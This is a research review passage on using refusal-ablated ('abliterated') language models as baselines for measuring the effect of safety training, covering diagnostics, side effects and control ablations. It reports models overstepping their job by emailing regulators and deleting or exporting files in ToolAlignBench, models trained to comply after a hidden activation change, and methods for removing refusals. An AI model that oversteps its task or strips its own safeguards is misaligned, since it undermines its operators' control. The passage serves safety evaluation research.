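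separation = (mean for harmful prompts − mean for harmless prompts) / pooled standard deviation.

A score above 3.5 counts as a pass, meaning that the safety-related structure appears intact.

Messenger also gave each of 14 models 20 harmful requests. Gemma-2-9B complied with 5% of them and had a separation of 4.66. A published ablated version complied with all 20 but still passed, with a separation of 4.54. Measuring at other layers didn't distinguish the two models, because their scores were almost the same throughout. A version of Llama-3.1-8B that its publisher had fine-tuned to be "uncensored" also passed, with a separation of 5.45 and a compliance rate of 97%.

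The scores are imprecise because they depend on 16 pairs of prompts. The 95% interval for the ablated Gemma runs from 2.5 to 6.6, so it might have failed with different prompts, but the original's interval also extends below the pass mark. Messenger also proposes checking that the cosine similarity between a model's direction and the original's is above 0.8. According to the paper, the ablated Gemma fails this check in most layers, with a similarity as low as 0.70 in one. But the average across layers was about 0.83, which would pass, so the result depends on whether the tester uses individual layers or the average.

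A likely explanation is that the separation measures whether the model represents harmful and harmless prompts differently, which it can do without refusing either. Messenger's results for Llama-3.1-8B show how much this can matter for a baseline.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Separation | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.67 | 57% |
| Ablated | 3.33 | 93% |
| Pretrained checkpoint | 0.69 | 75% |

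The ablated model seems to have no safety left when measured by compliance, since it complies more often than the pretrained checkpoint. The safety effect is also larger against the ablated model (36 points) than against the checkpoint (18 points), so any residual safety did not make the ablation's estimate smaller than the checkpoint's here. Measured by separation, however, the ablated model is more than halfway from the checkpoint to the original. A tester would measure an effect of 2.34 with the ablated model as the baseline and 4.98 with the checkpoint.

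The checkpoint also lacks instruction tuning, which could account for some of the 4.98. It probably doesn't account for much, because Dolphin 2.9.4, an assistant built on Llama-3.1-8B with refusals filtered out of its training data, had a separation of only 1.38. Safety training may therefore still have a substantial effect inside the ablated Llama, even though that effect no longer shows in its answers.

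Diagnostics that read the refusal direction itself have a different problem, because complete ablation sets that component to zero in the baseline. The original model will therefore differ from the baseline regardless of how the original uses the component. The reading for the ablated model would be zero even if that model still refused through another mechanism. The comparison is informative only if the tester measures something that the edit did not fix in advance.

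Two models can also match in their answers and in a reading of their activations, yet differ internally. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) trained versions of three small models to refuse as the originals do but comply after a small change to their activations. On direct harmful requests, the trained versions were at least as safe as the originals. The researchers also trained a probe, a simple classifier, on an original's activations to tell refusals from compliant answers, and it worked equally well on the original and its trained version.

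More active tests did distinguish the trained versions from the originals. The trained versions started complying after fewer steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples. An automated search for jailbreak text, tried on only one model, succeeded on 52% of requests to the trained version and 16% of requests to the original. Small changes to the activations, optimised for each prompt, produced harmful answers to 54–86% of prompts in the trained versions and 3–48% in the originals. Random changes of matched size produced them for at most 12%. Jiang and colleagues present this as proof that such models can exist, but not as evidence that ordinary training produces them. They found no large difference of this kind among four released safety-trained models.

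A baseline therefore has to suit the measure that the diagnostic uses. A high rate of unsafe answers is good evidence for using an ablated model in a test of answers, but it doesn't show that safety-related activations are gone. If the original and ablated models have similar activations, safety training may have changed them little, or the ablation may have left the change in place. Comparing with the pretrained checkpoint or a small matched training pair can help separate these explanations. The tester can also alter the activations that the diagnostic measures and see whether refusals change. If they don't, the measurement is poor evidence about why the model refuses.

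### Checks before accepting the baseline

The tester should give the ablated model harmful prompts that were not used to make it, and count refusals separately for each category. A good result on the prompts used to choose the edit may not hold on new ones. When Young compared methods, the method that did best on the prompts used to choose the edit also did best on new prompts in only 7 of 12 cases.

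An overall average can also hide large differences between sets of prompts. After edits that removed refusal directions, the newer Gemma kept 4.7 points more refusal than the older one on average, but 49.3 points more on requests for malicious code and 6.8 points less on four public benchmarks. If refusals remain common in one category, the tester should limit the conclusions to the other categories or find a better baseline.

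Running several independent ablations shows how much the result varies between runs. With a standard deviation of 9.2 points, the average of three runs has a standard error of about 5.3 points, and the average of five about 4.1. The extra runs take fairly little compute, since Young's searches for directions to remove took a median of 18 minutes per model on one data-centre GPU, even for models with 22 to 32 billion parameters. But averaging doesn't correct for safety behaviour that every run leaves in place, so Young also recommends trying at least two kinds of edit.

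Keeping the ablation run with the fewest refusals may be sensible for estimating what the model would do without safety training. Because the lowest of several noisy results is partly luck, the tester should choose the run using one set of prompts and report its score on another. The run with the fewest refusals may also have damaged the model most.

Finally, the tester has to check the content of the answers as well as their wording. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) describes an ablation of Gemma-2-9B that reduced formal refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 75%. Another 15% of the answers were deflections, which changed the subject or discussed the dangers without openly refusing, and only 10% were neither refusals nor deflections. A search for phrases such as "I cannot" would count the remaining 25% as compliance. Messenger's compliance rates come from such a search,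 limited to the first 250 characters, so some of the ablated Gemma's 20 "compliant" answers may also have been deflections.

Even before ablation, models differ in how openly they decline. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the non-compliant answers of 16 models. The Qwen models declined only implicitly in 22% to 34% of these answers, compared with 10% or less for most of the others. A search for refusal phrases will therefore miss more of the remaining safety behaviour in some model families than in others.

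Even when a language model is the judge, the result depends on the judge's instructions. The judge in *Refuse without Refusal* counts an answer as a refusal if it seems helpful but withholds the core information. The judge in the Safety Pretraining study counts even a partial attempt to fulfil the request as a non-refusal. An ablated model that responds to harmful requests with vague, surface-level advice would therefore show plenty of residual safety under the first judge's instructions and none under the second's.

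Young's results suggest that ablation makes these disagreements worse. A phrase search and WildGuard agreed less on the ablated models (0.39) than on the original ones (0.73), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Nobody checked by hand which judge was right. For each pair of models, Young recommends that people read about 100 answers on which the judges disagree and 50 on which they agree.

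Of the larger ablated models' answers that WildGuard did not count as refusals, another classifier rated 75.1% harmful. The rest may include both deflections, which would be residual safety behaviour, and failed attempts to comply. To tell these apart, a tester has to read the answers and also check how well the ablated model handles harmless tasks of similar difficulty.

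## Changes that ablation causes beyond safety

Side effects of ablation are easiest to find on tasks that the original model never refuses. Ablation has no refusals to remove on these tasks, so a difference between the original and ablated models suggests a side effect.

Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, built an experiment on this principle. Fafuła runs a simulated investment fund in which language models play analysts, debaters and a research director. The experiment used saved reports and debates about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, covering 18 weeks from March to July 2026. Four models took the research director's role and predicted whether each share would rise or fall. They were Google's Gemma-4-26B, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B and an ablated version of each, both from huihui-ai, a prolific publisher of ablated models. Each model made every prediction five times,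 which gives

60 · 18 · 5 · 4 = 21,600 decisions.

Weekly share prices are close to unpredictable, so a more capable model has almost no advantage. If one model predicts rises more often than another from the same evidence, the difference probably reflects inclination rather than skill. The two original models made 10,800 of the decisions and never refused.

### More optimism, with mixed effects on confidence

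Besides a prediction, each model gave a time horizon of one, two or four weeks, its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and one sentence on what counted against its decision. The table shows how the ablated models differed from their originals, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Change after ablation | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise, in points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
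| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| One-week horizons, in points | −0.24 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) |
| Words in the admission | +4.0 (3.8 to 4.2) | +7.4 (7.1 to 7.7) |
| Words of uncertainty, per 100 | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Words of concession, per 100 | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |

Both ablated models were more optimistic. A tester who treated the ablated Gemma as Gemma without safety training would conclude that the training made Gemma 12.2 points less likely to predict a rise.

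Both versions of each model received the same evidence, so the 15.4% rise in the main Polish share index over the period does not explain the gap. The ablated models also made more optimistic predictions in weeks when the market fell, by 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen. This optimism improved trading results in rising weeks and worsened them in falling weeks. On the 20 largest companies, the ablated Gemma's predictions would have earned 0.57% a week in rising weeks, while the original's would have lost 0.04%. In falling weeks, the ablated model's predictions would have lost 0.61% a week, while the original's would have gained 0.05%. A tester with data only from rising weeks might have reported that ablation improves investment skill.

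The opposite changes in confidence are statistically clear, but Gemma's average changed by less than a hundredth of the scale. The share of its answers with stated confidence at or below 0.60 changed more, rising from 16% to 30%. Despite this lower stated confidence, its five repeated predictions agreed with one another about as often as before.

Loss of ability does not seem to explain the results. All four models always gave answers in the required format. Qwen did equally well before and after ablation on Fafuła's other checks of instruction following, although its choice of time horizon changed more than anything else in the experiment. After ablation, Gemma got slightly worse at naming a specific event that would reverse its decision, and the share of its answers containing a concrete price or level fell from 95% to 85%.

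### What the registered predictions support

Fafuła registered three predictions before collecting the data. One was that ablation would make the models more optimistic, and the data confirmed it.

Another prediction was that the original models would give more answers with a confidence of 0.45 or lower than the ablated ones. Such answers were rare in all the models. Their share was zero for both versions of Gemma, and ablation lowered Qwen's by only 0.15 points (0.06 to 0.24), so Fafuła counts the prediction as unconfirmed. Fafuła chose the 0.60 threshold after seeing the data, and with that threshold Gemma's share changed in the opposite direction to the prediction.

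The remaining prediction was that the original models would express more doubt in their admissions than the ablated ones. The plan was to fix the list of doubtful words before the run, but Fafuła fixed it afterwards and therefore treats the result as exploratory. The result depends heavily on which words are counted. Both ablated models used fewer words such as "risk" and "uncertain". When the list also includes concessions such as "although", ablation raises Gemma's score by 0.43 per 100 words and lowers Qwen's by 1.17.

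The increase in optimism is therefore the best-supported finding, and it appeared separately among the 20 large companies and the 40 medium-sized ones. How far it generalizes is unknown, because Fafuła tested one task in Polish, with one role, one sampling setting and ablated models from one publisher. The optimism might be specific to investments or part of a generally more positive attitude. Fafuła also did not ablate a random direction for comparison, so a different edit of the same size might have had the same effect.

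Fafuła attributes the opposite changes in confidence to differences between the original models, because the same publisher, huihui-ai, ablated both. But huihui-ai has not fully disclosed its procedure and may have edited different layers or used different strengths in the two models. Those differences could partly explain the result.

Fafuła also argues that the ablated models were not simply speaking more freely, since there were no refusals to remove and a general loss of inhibition should have raised confidence in both models. The absence of refusals is good evidence that the edit affected more than refusal. However, safety training may also have taught the models to stress risks when asked about investments. If so, part of the added optimism would be a loss of safety behaviour, broadly defined. Gemma's tiny average change in confidence is only weak evidence against this.

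### A downloaded model is more than its weights

Fafuła discarded the first set of results for the ablated Gemma because it was faulty. A model repository contains a chat template, a tokenizer and configuration files as well as weights, and the ablated Gemma's repository had an older chat template than Google's. The older template mishandled the format in which the experiment's software passed messages, and inserted the system prompt as a fragment of program data, with brackets around it and written-out codes in place of line breaks. The original model received the same prompt as ordinary text.

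Anyone comparing these two models would have measured the effects of both the garbled prompt and the ablation. Fafuła found the fault by checking the prompts token by token against the logged token counts, then repeated all 5,400 decisions with Google's template. The increase in optimism among the large companies was greater in the new run, at 14.3 points, so the fault had made it look smaller. The ablated Qwen's template also differed from the original's, but the two produced identical prompts.

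An earlier pilot had a more serious problem. Its two models had been quantised (stored with fewer bits per number to save memory) using different tools. One also had a patched chat template and a transplanted router, the component that decides which parts of the network process each token. The pilot's main finding was that ablation removed doubt, because low-confidence answers disappeared. With uncompressed models from the original publishers and huihui-ai, ablation made low-confidence answers from Gemma more common. The only pilot result that kept its direction was the decline in words of uncertainty.

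The models' predictions were also less consistent in the pilot, where five repeated predictions disagreed in 45% of cases, compared with 5% to 9% in the main experiment. Fafuła attributes much of this difference to the compression and a more complicated prompt.

Fafuła concludes that such faults are usual in studies of models modified by the public. Two cases from one research project can't show how common the faults are, but both faults produced results that looked plausible enough to publish.

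Saving the model can also change it. For one method in Young's comparison of older and newer releases, the software had to refit the edit when exporting the model. The exported Gemma-4-31B had a first-token divergence of 0.107, just above the 0.1 limit it had met during the search. Measurements made during the search therefore do not always describe the file that users download.

A tester who uses a published ablated model should compare every file with the original's, run both models at the same numerical precision, and use the original's template and tokenizer for both unless the edit requires otherwise. The tester should also confirm that both models receive exactly the same tokens. Matching file names or settings don't guarantee this, since the same template can produce different text in different software. Editing the original model during inference avoids most of these problems.

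### Loss of mathematical ability

Ablation can damage a model's abilities as well as change its inclinations. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (Young, 2025) tested four ablation tools on 16 chat models with about 7 to 15 billion parameters. Only one tool, Heretic, worked on all 16. Scores for both the original and ablated versions are available for only three models and three tools. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K mathematics problems that each version solved.

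| Model | Original | Heretic | DECCP | ErisForge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.58 | 40.11 | 43.59 | 44.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 48.52 | 48.37 | 47.61 | 48.29 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.89 | 52.08 | 72.40 | 70.51 |

The changes range from +1.51 to −18.81 points, and both extremes come from Yi. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the gain of 1.51 could easily be chance, but the loss of 18.81 is too large for that. A tester who used Heretic's version of Yi as the baseline might report that safety training had improved the model's mathematics by nearly 19 points.

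Averages hide how much the damage varies between models. Heretic lowered the three scores by an average of 7.8 points, but by only 2.3 without Yi. Other abilities declined less. Even Heretic's version of Yi lost only about 1.5 points on each of two tests, one of general knowledge and one of common sense. A check on harmless tasks that used only those two tests would have missed most of the damage.

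Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may use some of the same parts of the network. The results for Yi are also consistent with a problem in Heretic's edit, since the other two tools left Yi's mathematics score nearly unchanged. Heretic tries many combinations of layers and strengths and keeps one, whereas DECCP and ErisForge apply a single edit. Young ran each tool once per model, so another Heretic search might have done less damage. The scoring also required a strict answer format, so some of the points could have been lost on correct answers in the wrong format.

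The comparison also makes it hard to tell which tool is best, because it gives refusal rates only for Heretic. An edit that barely changes a model will preserve its mathematical ability but also leave its refusals in place. To compare tools fairly, a tester would have to adjust them until they removed about the same share of refusals, then measure what each one had damaged.

Across the eight models for which Young reports Heretic's refusal counts, those that kept fewer refusals also tended to have lower first-token divergence on harmless prompts. Zephyr-7B kept 2 refusals out of 100 and had a divergence of 0.076, whereas StableLM-2-12B kept 54 and had a divergence of 1.605. Some models seem to be hard to ablate, so their baselines retain a lot of safety behavior and also change a lot in other ways.

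### Why a small first-token change is not enough

Ablation tools often measure collateral change by the divergence of the first token, which is a weak guide to capability loss. The 2025 comparison treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation, but in its own results, Heretic's edit of DeepSeek had a divergence of only 0.043 and lowered the GSM8K score by 4.5 points. Heretic's edit of Mistral had a divergence of 0.317 and lowered the score by 0.15 points. In the later study of newer models, Young likewise found that a limit on first-token divergence did not limit capability loss.

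A measure that compares only the openings of answers before and after ablation misses most of the work. An ablated model may begin a mathematics solution with the same word as before and make an arithmetic mistake 50 tokens later that spoils the rest. A harmless change of wording can also produce a high value. The measure takes little compute and is useful for finding edits that badly damage the model, but testers still need to run full tasks.

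Some newer methods try to reduce the damage by changing the edit itself. One of them removes from the refusal direction the part that lies along the average activation on harmless prompts. If u is the direction of that average, scaled to length 1, the tester replaces r with

r − u(uᵀr)

and scales the result to length 1 again. In the earlier two-dimensional example, r was (0.6, 0.8), with refusal as the first coordinate and chemistry as the second. If u is (0, 1), the new direction is (1, 0), and ablating it removes only refusal.

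The method depends on the harmless average containing little that matters for refusal. If u were (1, 0), the new direction would be (0, 1), and the ablation would remove chemistry and keep all of the refusal. Another refinement restores the original length of each row of the edited matrices, because shortening the rows also weakens the signals the layer passes on. According to Young, the evidence for both refinements comes mostly from blog posts.

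### Reporting wrongdoing to outsiders

Lower mathematics scores are clearly a collateral change, because hardly anyone would count arithmetic as safety behaviour. Other changes are harder to classify. *ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) asked models to summarise and log a company's confidential documents in 128 scenarios, which the researchers wrote with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Half the scenarios contained evidence of wrongdoing, such as the distribution of expired medicine, and half had the same format but nothing suspicious.

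The models could write to the log, send emails, and export, change or delete files. An email to a regulator, a journalist or the police counted as external contact. The researchers classed external contact and exporting or tampering with files as misaligned because these actions went beyond the assigned job. Each model went through every scenario five times, giving 320 runs with evidence of wrongdoing. The table gives the percentage of those runs with each kind of behaviour, before and after the removal of safety training.

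| Model | External contact | Any misaligned action |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.4 → 6.9 | 57.8 → 30.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 27.5 → 0.3 | 84.1 → 65.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5 → 18.4 | 61.6 → 86.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 7.2 → 5.0 | 52.5 → 64.1 |

Keluskar and colleagues call all four modified models "abliterated" and conclude that the comparison isolates the contribution of safety training. But the modified Mistral and Llama are Dolphin models, whose developers make "uncensored" assistants by further training. OpenRouter's *Venice* (2025) lists the Mistral one as a fine-tuned variant of Mistral's own chat model. The exact Llama version is unclear, but the developers of one such model, Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B*, trained Meta's pretrained checkpoint on new instructions, including examples of calling tools.

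Training a model on new examples of tool use could easily change how often it sends emails. Only the Gemma and Qwen pairs use models that their publishers present as ablations of the original. The Mistral and Llama pairs use external reference models, so Mistral's fall from 27.5% to 0.3%, the largest relative change in the table, doesn't show what ablation does, and neither does Llama's lack of change.

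Qwen's external contact fell from 23 runs to 16, which could be due to chance. The evidence that ablation reduces reporting to outsiders therefore comes from Gemma, where the drop is far too large to be due to chance.

Even in Gemma, the ablation may have affected emailing in general. Over all 128 scenarios, external contact fell from 26.4% to 5.0%. Since half the scenarios contained no wrongdoing, the rate in that half must have fallen from about 9.4% to about 3.1%. Emails to people inside the company also fell, from 51.7% to 23.4% over all scenarios.

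If the ablation had cut external emails in the wrongdoing scenarios by the same two thirds as on harmless documents, the rate of external contact would have fallen to about 14%. It fell to 6.9%, so the ablated model probably also responded less to the wrongdoing itself. This calculation is rough, and safety training may also have influenced the emails about harmless documents. Keluskar and colleagues suspect that some models see wrongdoing where there is none, and safety training could have encouraged this.

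### The definition of safety decides how the change counts

If the ablated Gemma really is less likely to report wrongdoing, whether this counts as lost safety or collateral change depends on what the safety diagnostic was meant to measure.

| What counts as safety behaviour | What the fall from 43.4% to 6.9% means |
|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Collateral change, because nobody made a harmful request |
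| Protecting the public from harm | Loss of safety behaviour |
| Keeping to the assigned job | Improvement in safety, because the model oversteps its instructions less often |

Each definition is reasonable for someone. A developer testing refusals needs the narrow definition, a regulator may care most about the public, and a company that handles confidential documents wants to know whether the model will stay within its assigned job. Keluskar and colleagues score the models from the company's point of view, though they accept that reporting could be right from the public's.

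The definition of safety training also determines which model, trained without it, would supply Y(0, z). If safety training means only the examples of refusals, that model would still have had any other training that taught Gemma to care about public welfare. It might report wrongdoing about as often as the original, in which case most of the 36.5-point difference would be collateral change. If safety training includes everything that taught Gemma to protect people, the model might report far less often, in which case most of the difference would be a safety effect.

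Nobody has measured Y(0, z) for Gemma under either definition, so choosing a definition does not by itself show what caused the change, but it determines what evidence the tester should look for. For example, under the broad definition, a small matched pair of training runs, one with safety data and one without, could show whether adding the data makes a model more likely to contact a regulator.

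Testers should choose their definition of safety before they see the results, because choosing it afterwards lets them support almost any conclusion. Someone who wanted to show that ablation makes models dangerous could count both Gemma's fewer reports and Qwen's more frequent misaligned actions as losses of safety. But they would be using the public's definition for Gemma and the employer's for Qwen. Under the employer's definition, Gemma became safer and Qwen less safe.

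### Removing a learned denial

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) raises the same difficulty in a setting without harmful content. The researchers added a direction that represents a concept, such as bread, to the activations of Gemma3-27B and asked whether it detected an injected thought. The original model reported an injected thought in 10.8% of trials with an injection and in none of the trials without one. Ablating the refusal direction raised these rates to 63.8% and 7.3%. Four other models showed similar changes.

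The researchers suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial partly depends on the refusal direction. They also fine-tuned the original models, without ablation, to prefer answers that affirm such states, and detection again rose substantially. This supports their explanation, although fine-tuning can also have side effects.

The ablated model may not have become better at sensing injections. Assume that an injection raises a noisy internal signal by a fixed amount d, and that the model says yes whenever the signal exceeds a threshold t. With normally distributed noise, and with d and t in units of its standard deviation, the rates for the ablated model give

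t = 1.45 and t − d = −0.35, so d ≈ 1.8.

If the original model has the same d, its detection rate of 10.8% implies a threshold of about 3.0 and a false alarm rate of only 0.1%, which is hard to distinguish from the observed rate of zero. The results are therefore consistent with ablation leaving the model's sensitivity to injections unchanged while greatly lowering its threshold for reporting them.

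For a tester who defines safety behaviour as refusing harmful requests, that readiness is collateral change. But if the developer had deliberately trained the model to deny having thoughts as part of its safety policy, the same readiness would mean that the ablation had removed some of the safety training. The ablated Gemma also became incoherent under stronger injections, which is collateral change under either definition.

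## Control experiments and analysis

Under any definition of safety, part of the difference between the original and the ablated model may come from the mere act of editing the network. To measure that part, the tester runs the same prompts on a model with a control ablation, which is an equally large modification aimed at something other than safety. If the control changes the results as much as the real ablation does, the tester has no grounds for attributing the difference to the refusal mechanism.

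### An edit that changes nothing

The easiest control to run is an empty edit, in which the tester runs the ablation software with nothing selected for removal. If the software always picks the most probable token, the answers should match the original model's word for word. *SafeEvo* includes this check, and its empty edit reproduced the original answers exactly.

If a model with an empty edit does not match the unedited model, the software itself is altering the model or the prompt. For edited weights, the tester should save and reload the unedited model through the same export steps, which also catches template and quantisation faults. An empty edit does not test what happens when the software removes something.

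### A random edit of the same size

*SafeEvo* tested its circuits on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Each circuit is a set of feed-forward entries. The researchers found it with a search that rewarded those entries for refusing on their own and the rest of the network for complying. As a control, they zeroed a random set with the same number of entries in each matrix. The table gives the unsafe rates in percent.

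| Model | Unmodified | Circuit zeroed | Random set zeroed | Circuit minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 48.43 | 91.19 | 49.06 | 42.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.70 | 88.68 | 64.15 | 24.5 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.14 | 88.05 | 35.22 | 52.8 |

Qwen has the smallest circuit effect of the three models once the effect of random ablation is subtracted, although without that control it seems to depend on its circuit the most. Zeroing the circuit raised Qwen's unsafe rate by 56 points, compared with 43 in Llama and 46 in Mistral, but ablating the random set raised Qwen's rate by 31 points. The researchers call the increases under random ablation "much smaller", which is fair for Llama and Mistral but overstated for Qwen, where the increase was more than half as large as the one from zeroing the circuit.

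In Llama's control experiment, the random set caused a good deal of general disruption as measured by the refusal rate, but almost none as measured by the unsafe rate. It cut refusals from 88 to 60 while adding only one harmful answer. Some of the lost refusals may have been answers that declined and then complied, which already counted as harmful. Others may have turned into unusable text.

The researchers drew only one random set per model. If a circuit were no better than a random set, it would beat a single random draw half the time. With k draws, the chance of beating all k is 1/(k + 1), so it takes 19 draws to bring that chance to 5%. The gaps in the table are large and go in the same direction in all three models, so luck is unlikely to explain the overall result. But one draw doesn't show how much the effect varies between random sets, and another draw in Qwen might have raised the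 unsafe rate by 5 points or by 50.

A circuit can outperform a random set without being unique. When the researchers repeated their search on the same checkpoint, the circuits they found overlapped by only 26%, although each could produce refusals on its own. The Llama and Qwen models were pretrained checkpoints, so the experiment tests how refusal works in those networks, not the effect of later safety training.

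Small models may be more easily disturbed by random edits. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) ablated random directions in Qwen3 models of several sizes. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this raised the unsafe rate from 22% to 45%, while ablating the usual refusal direction raised it to 80%. Random ablation therefore produced about two fifths of the increase produced by ablating the refusal direction.

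Removing up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rate in the models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Removing the usual refusal direction also had little effect, raising the unsafe rate from zero to 7% and 6%, respectively. An unchanged control does not show that the real ablation worked. But removing five directions found with Winninger's own method raised the 8-billion-parameter model's unsafe rate to 73%, which is good evidence that those directions matter for refusal.

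Removing a random direction is also a gentler edit than it looks. In a space with d dimensions, the component of an activation h along a random direction typically has size

‖h‖ / √d.

Activations in Qwen3-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so removing one random direction changes an activation by about 1.6% of its length, and removing ten changes it by about 5%. Removing a refusal direction usually causes a larger change on harmful prompts, because the tester chose that direction to separate them from harmless ones. If the change is 20%, the edit is about four times as large as removing ten random directions. The tester can match the real ablation by subtracting a vector of the same length as the one it removes, but pointing in a random direction. Controls that zero random sets of entries can also make too small an edit, because zeroing barely active entries changes very little.

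### A direction for a harmless concept

A direction for a harmless concept, such as sentiment or formality, is a stricter control because it carries information the model uses. If ablating it does not reduce refusals, the tester can rule out the explanation that refusals disappear whenever an edit removes such information.

This kind of control would also help with the circuits above, because the random sets were not chosen by a search. A tester could run the same search for a harmless behavior, such as writing in short sentences, and zero the resulting circuit.

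*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) used harmless-concept controls to study political refusals, such as a Chinese model declining to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Frank ablated a sentiment, a formality and a random direction at six layers in each of five models, giving 18 control conditions per model. The largest change in the refusal rate among these controls was 8.3 points. Ablating the political direction eliminated refusals, so Frank concludes that this direction has a specific effect.

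That conclusion rests on small numbers, and a control is informative only if the original model refuses often enough for the tester to see a fall. DeepSeek-R1-7B originally refused only 2 of 48 prompts, and its largest control change was also two prompts, so a control may have removed every refusal. Phi-4-mini's 8.3 points came from a rise in refusals from three to seven. Qwen3-8B refused more often, on 17 of 72 prompts, but a political direction computed from a broad set of topics removed only about three or four of those refusals, while the largest control change was two. The direction that eliminated refusals completely in that model targeted Tiananmen alone.

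The concept also has to be unrelated to refusal. Formality is a doubtful choice for models that refuse in formal language, because removing it might change how they refuse.

### Shuffled labels

For this control, the tester randomly swaps the "harmful" and "harmless" labels on the prompts, then recomputes the direction and ablates it. The prompts, layer and calculation stay the same. If the shuffled direction reduces refusals as much as the real one, the effect comes from the procedure or from something the prompts share, not from the distinction between harmful and harmless.

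Shuffling labels is especially useful for diagnostics that read activations. Frank trained a probe on 48 prompts to tell politically sensitive questions from others, and it classified all 48 correctly in every model. Probes that separated food from technology also scored 100%. From the third layer of Qwen3-8B onwards, probes trained on randomly shuffled labels did too, because 48 points in 4,096 dimensions are easy to separate however they are labeled.

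On prompts kept out of training, the shuffled labels gave about 50%, chance level, while the real labels gave 73% to 100%. A perfect score on the training prompts is therefore not evidence that a model represents harm, so a tester comparing an original model with an ablated one should use the score on new prompts.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used shuffled labels as one of three controls in a study of steering rather than ablation. Raj steered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards or away from seven behaviours, including refusal. Raj chose the layer and strength on one set of data, then tested 109 fixed settings on new questions with two possible answers. The learned directions changed the probability of the targeted answer by 12.4 points on average. The average effect of the shuffled-label directions ranged from −1.1 to 0.9 points across the four models.

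Individual shuffled directions did better than those averages suggest. Raj made 20 for each setting, and in 30 of the 109 settings the learned direction failed to exceed the 97.5th percentile of the shuffled ones. This is probably because random swaps rarely cancel the real difference exactly. The small remainder can point either way, and rescaling the vector to full length enlarges it. A single shuffled direction can therefore mislead a tester either way, so it is better to make many.

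### Equal disruption of unrelated answers

Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model to very different degrees, so Raj also matched the controls by effect. For each learned direction, Raj measured the average KL divergence it caused in next-token probabilities on 48 prompts about the six other behaviours. Raj then scaled random directions until their divergence was within 10% of that value.

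| Control, 20 draws per setting | What it matches | Average effect in the four models, in points | Settings in which the learned direction clearly won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | Length of the added vector | −0.1 to 0.4 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | Prompts, calculation and length | −1.1 to 0.9 | 79 of 109 |
| Scaled random direction | Disruption of unrelated answers | 0.0 to 1.4 | 92 of 109 |

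The control matched on disruption was harder to beat than the one matched on length alone, so a tester who stopped after the plain random directions would have been a little too confident. However, in Mistral, only 82% of matching attempts reached the target divergence, and the comparison leaves out the failed attempts. Next-token divergence is also only a rough guide to damage.

For an ablation, the unrelated prompts should be ones the original model never refuses. Otherwise the control has to match some of the safety effect as well as the damage.

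### A range of strengths

The tester should repeat the real and control ablations at several strengths. In the formula h' = h − α r(rᵀh), α = 1 removes the whole component along the refusal direction r. When α is above 1, the component changes sign, so α = 2 reverses it and α = 8 multiplies it by −7. Edits with α above 1 therefore push the model away from refusal rather than just removing its refusal component.

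Frank edited one layer at a time in Qwen3-8B, using strengths (α) from 2 to 20. Most political refusals persisted at 2, none remained at 8, and the answers lost coherence at 20. Across the sweep, 39% of the answers named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Ablating a safety direction in the same model produced no wrong events. Frank takes the errors as a sign that this model stores facts and censorship together, but reversing a component many times over could also cause them. Results at α = 1 would help distinguish the two explanations.

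A convincing result holds over a range of ablation strengths. Refusals should fall as α approaches 1, while scores on neutral tasks and the results of the control ablation stay about the same. A safety effect needs another explanation if it appears at only one strength or grows with the damage to the model's general performance.

Choosing the best strength after seeing all the results makes an edit look better than it is. Raj chose each strength to give the largest behavioural effect within a limit on lost accuracy in three capability tests, then checked the effect and the accuracy loss on new data. Only 9 of 24 edits passed both checks with a limit of one percentage point, compared with 40 of 55 with a limit of three points. The edits chosen under the three-point limit lowered accuracy by an average of 10.2 points on GSM8K, a test Raj had not used to choose the strengths. Each edit was tested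 on only 64 problems, so 42 of the 56 individual changes could have been due to chance.

### Reading the controls together

*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) proposes rules for what a tester may claim after an ablation. It focuses on security work, where a model may refuse a legitimate request, such as one to repair vulnerable code.

| Result | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| Refusals fall, task success stays the same | The ablation reduced refusals |
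| Refusals fall, task success rises, general ability holds | The model became more useful for authorised tasks |
| Refusals fall, general ability falls | Refusal and ability may depend on the same parts of the network |
| Refusals fall, unsafe compliance rises | The model became easier to misuse |
| A random edit gives the same result | The test does not validate the chosen direction |

They tested three small Qwen2.5 models on 30 authorised security tasks, 20 general tasks and 10 requests that a model should decline. Unsafe compliance is the share of those 10 requests that the model answered with procedural content. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are averages over the three models.

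| Condition | Security score | Refusals of security tasks | General score | Unsafe compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| One refusal direction removed | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Random direction removed | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
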